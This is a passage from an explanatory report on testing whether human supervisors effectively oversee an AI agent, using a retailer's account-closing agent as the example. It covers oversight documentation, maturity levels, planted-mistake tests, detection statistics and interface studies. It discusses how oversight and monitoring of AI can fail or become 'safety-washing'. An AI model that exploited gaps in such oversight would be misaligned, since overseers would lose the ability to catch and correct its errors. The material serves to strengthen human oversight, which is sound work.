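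The conditions can affect one another. In a drone experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a crash, than those with one. A manager whose objections change nothing may therefore also come to feel that she understands less. These findings concern participants' perceptions, so a supervisor who feels in control still has to pass the test with the button.

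Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. They read Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring a minimum level, but do not say how much is enough in a given setting, so the retailer has to choose its own pass mark, preferably before it sees the results.

### Documenting what the supervision is for

A test also needs a claim to check. Manheim and Homewood propose a form with seven fields for every method of control or oversight. For the batch approvals, it might look like this:

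| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Batch approval |
| Timing and type | During the run; human control |
| Risks it addresses | Closing the account of a customer who has not left |
| Human involvement | The manager reads six order histories from each batch of 50, then approves or rejects the batch |
| Conditions for it to work | She is at work, the histories load, and closures wait for her answer |
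| Ways it can fail | She approves without reading, or the sample misses a rare kind of customer |
| Review plan | Planted mistakes every three months and after each model update |

The risks should come from the company's wider risk assessment. Manheim and Homewood want the documentation to be public or open to outside reviewers. They argue that without such a case, outsiders can't tell whether a claim of oversight is real or "safety-washing", a show of safety that reduces no risk.

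They also adapt a Microsoft scheme to rate the maturity of a team's supervision on five levels:

1. The team doesn't define its risks, or it uses supervision without measuring it or knowing how it addresses them. It publishes no documentation.
2. The team publicises its methods, but they miss key risks.
3. The team publicly and correctly matches methods to risks but has no full process for monitoring all the important ones.
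4. The team also analyses trade-offs and documents suitable measures, but only for some stages of the system's life, or without continuous monitoring and reviews planned in advance.
5. The team covers all appropriate risks, including those disclosed for similar systems. It documents its measures before even internal use, and watches for new uses, risks and changes to the system.

Before the 300 closures, the retailer was at level 2 at best, since its commitment record didn't mention seasonal customers. The scale helps find gaps like this. But no level specifies how many mistakes a supervisor has to catch, so a team could have thorough documentation and a supervisor who misses most mistakes.

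*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight by its results, assessing it by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. It separates a task layer, where the AI system and its users do the work, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work, assess the risk, decide and intervene.

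The oversight layer often has to be divided further. At the retailer, the manager would provide real-time oversight by rejecting a batch. A colleague would provide systemic oversight by studying several months of closures and redesigning the agent's instructions, and a compliance officer would provide compliance oversight by enforcing the law and the company's contracts. The manager can pass on a problem she can't fix herself, such as a faulty search that affects every branch, so a test should check whether her warning reaches someone who can act on it.

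Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. These trials show that the template can reveal a design flaw on paper, but they didn't measure whether harm decreased afterwards.

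### Planting mistakes

The most direct test is to put known mistakes into the supervisor's normal work and see what she does. A colleague, not the manager, should prepare it:

1. Choose realistic mistakes from past complaints, reopened accounts and the agent's own test runs. Each should break a particular commitment or go against a stated purpose.
2. Record the correct answer for every item, and have a second person check that the supposedly sound items really are sound.
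3. Mix the mistakes into ordinary batches. Use the copy of the database, or have the program hold the planted closures so that no customer loses an account.
4. Agree with the manager beforehand that tests will happen, but don't tell her when they start or what they contain.
5. Record which items she flags, how long she takes to intervene and how demanding she finds the work.
6. Follow each intervention to its end and check whether it repaired the harm.
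7. Discuss the results with her afterwards, and repeat the test after every model update.

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, detection varied so widely between tasks that a company could make the same supervisor look excellent or hopeless by choosing different mistakes for the test. The company should therefore keep the difficulty similar from one test to the next. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures in advance, so a good score applies only to the kinds of mistake in the test.

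The manager's response time matters because the agent keeps working until it is stopped. If the agent closes 100 accounts an hour and the manager takes 12 minutes to stop it after the first visible sign of a mistake, it closes another 20 accounts. Dissanayake and colleagues measured workload with the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on matters such as effort and time pressure. The retailer can use it to see whether a higher detection rate comes with exhaustion.

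Step 6 is easy to neglect. In that experiment, participants recognised the hidden mistake in 30 cases through checks aimed at the task's requirements, but failed to correct it in four of those cases. Similarly, a manager at the retailer might reopen a customer's account without noticing that the loyalty points are gone.

When she misses a mistake, the follow-up should find out why. Gaube and colleagues compare monitoring to detecting a signal and name three things that have to go right: the information is available, the person notices it, and the person interprets it correctly. If the order history never loaded, someone should repair the screen. If it loaded but she overlooked it, a better layout may help. If she read it and thought that four December orders meant nothing, she needs to learn about the Christmas trade.

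### What a score of 12 out of 20 means

Suppose the manager reviews 200 proposed closures, of which 20 are planted mistakes and 180 are sound:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted mistakes | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Sound closures | 6 | 174 | 180 |

She caught 12 of the 20 mistakes, or 60 per cent. With so few mistakes, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, running from roughly 36 to 81 per cent, so the retailer can't tell whether she misses one such mistake in five or nearly two in three. Even if she had caught all 20, the interval would have started at about 83 per cent.

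She also flagged 6 of the 180 sound closures, a false-alarm rate of 3.3 per cent, with an interval of roughly 1 to 7 per cent. Someone should recheck those six, since the agent may have made a real mistake that nobody planted.

Of her 18 alarms, 12 were right, or two thirds. This share depends on how common mistakes are, and in the test they made up a tenth of the items. Suppose she reviewed all 2,400 accounts, catching mistakes and raising false alarms at the same rates as in the test. With 300 wrong closures among them, she would raise about 180 correct alarms and 70 false ones, so 72 per cent would be right. With only 24 wrong closures, she would raise about 14 correct alarms and 79 false ones, so only 15 per cent would be right. Her ability would be the same, but most of her alarms would be false, and colleagues might start to ignore them.

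The detection rate also covers only the accounts the manager looks at. Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation. If she reads 12 per cent of the order histories, catches 60 per cent of the mistakes she sees, and the company fully restores 9 of every 12 accounts she flags, the product is 0.12 × 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.054, so by this measure her review repairs about one mistake in 19. That is a fair estimate for isolated mistakes, but it is too low for the December customers, because one discovery can lead her to stop the run and correct the definition for all of them.

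### Whether the commitment record helped

Suppose the manager reviews another 200 closures of similar difficulty without the commitment record and catches 7 of 20 planted mistakes. The record seems to have raised the detection rate from 35 to 60 per cent.

The difference could easily be due to chance. If the record had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up in about one comparison in five (Fisher's exact test, *p* = 0.20). The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 5 points worse with the record to 50 points better. The retailer has no good reason to drop the record on this evidence, but it can't claim that the record works.

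To see how many mistakes a convincing comparison needs, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two true detection rates. For an 80 per cent chance of finding the difference with the usual 5 per cent threshold, the number needed in each condition is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With rates of 60 and 35 per cent, this is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2275) / 0.0625, or about 59. Fisher's test is stricter and needs about 70. If the record really raises detection only from 50 to 60 per cent, the number rises to about 385. The retailer should make the trial large enough to detect the smallest improvement that would justify keeping the record, because a 25-point gap in a small trial may be due to chance.

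If one item in ten contains a planted mistake, reaching 59 mistakes per condition takes 1,180 items across both conditions, or about six and a half hours of reviewing at 20 seconds each. At one in 100, which may be closer to normal work, it takes 11,800 items and more than 65 hours. The higher rate saves time, but it may make the manager more alert than usual and inflate her score. A company could use the higher rate to compare two arrangements, and plant mistakes less often over a longer period to estimate everyday performance.

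If the manager always works without the record first, practice alone could explain a better second score. To avoid this, the colleague should prepare two matched sets of mistakes and alternate the conditions between sessions. He should also compare false alarms. If she caught more mistakes with the record but flagged 60 sound closures instead of 6, she may just have become more inclined to object.

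A test of one manager shows only how well she supervises, so the retailer needs to test several to draw conclusions about supervisors in general. Results from the same person are correlated, because a careful person catches more mistakes throughout. Suppose separate groups work with and without the record, each person reviews ten planted mistakes, and the correlation is 0.1. The retailer then has to multiply the required number of mistakes by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. This raises it from 59 to about 112 in each group, which takes 12 supervisors per group.

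A model update calls for a new test even if the agent seems as accurate as before. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 per cent reliability target, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. On a list of 2,400 accounts, the difference is about 230 reviews.

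### Studies that changed the interface or the work

Planted mistakes can show that supervision is weak, but the retailer then needs to know what might improve it. Two related projects studied the supervisor's screen and daily work. In Faas, Kerstan and colleagues' *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), four groups of three people from psychology and computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, under 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating.

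The workshop participants wanted a clear role, insight into how the system reached its grades, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with other overseers and the system. Each group then built its ideal interface out of paper. Faas and colleagues combined the results with SMART, a theory of job design in which good work is stimulating, gives people mastery and autonomy, connects them to others and remains tolerable. From this they drew up twelve points for designers to consider. The workshops show what overseers want, but paper mock-ups can't show whether overseers would find more wrong grades with these interfaces.

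*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* applied these ideas to a real job. For three months, the researchers followed eight university tutors who reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. Early on, the tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything.

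In week 9, the researchers introduced a new interface that let tutors filter and save conversations, share them with one another, message students and receive responses to their comments. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' earlier comments, so that the tutors could see their comments have an effect.

Tutors liked choosing which conversations to review, and one said that sharing them created "a sense of community". Ratings of mastery rose for all but one tutor. But although tutors praised the sharing feature, all but one rated the task's connection to other people the same as before or lower. They also remained unsure whether their comments mattered. The researchers conclude that a better interface can't make up for a missing link between an overseer's intervention and its effect. This is a reason for the retailer to tell the manager what became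 of each correction.

The study had eight tutors and no comparison group, and it made several changes at once, so it can't show which change caused which effect. The end of the semester may also have affected the ratings. The study mainly measured the tutors' experiences and didn't count how many bad answers they caught.

Dissanayake and colleagues did count detections. After participants had seen their results, the share of cases in which they produced evidence of the hidden mistake rose from 42 per cent in the first round to 57 per cent in the second, although that rise alone could be due to chance. They were no more likely to make extra checks in the second round (91 per cent of cases, against 92 in the first).

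### Which studies tested commitments or shared mental models

Some of the experiments described earlier bear more directly on the two ideas the retailer relies on:

| Study | What changed | What the researchers measured | Bearing on the two ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Feigh | Some people learned how simulated agents worked and erred | Scores, speed and effort | Direct test of the supervisor's mental model, but not of whether the agent shared it |
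| Wei and colleagues | Language models kept a ledger of their promises | Whether the models handled promises correctly | Direct test of a commitment record, without a human supervisor |
| He and colleagues | People could edit the agent's plan | Trust and task success | Indirect: nobody measured shared understanding |
| Zhou and colleagues | People checked the work at intermediate points | Time and preference | Indirect |
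| Dissanayake and colleagues | People saw their results between rounds | Mistakes fixed | Indirect |
| *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* | Tutors received new features and saw the assistant change | Their experience of the work | Indirect |
| Faas and colleagues | Nothing yet; people designed interfaces on paper | What overseers said they needed | Indirect |

None of the seven studies tested whether human supervisors catch more planted mistakes when they have a commitment record. The retailer could run that experiment itself. The comparison group should receive a document of the same length about the same accounts, but without the commitments. Otherwise, any improvement might come from spending more time reading about the customers.
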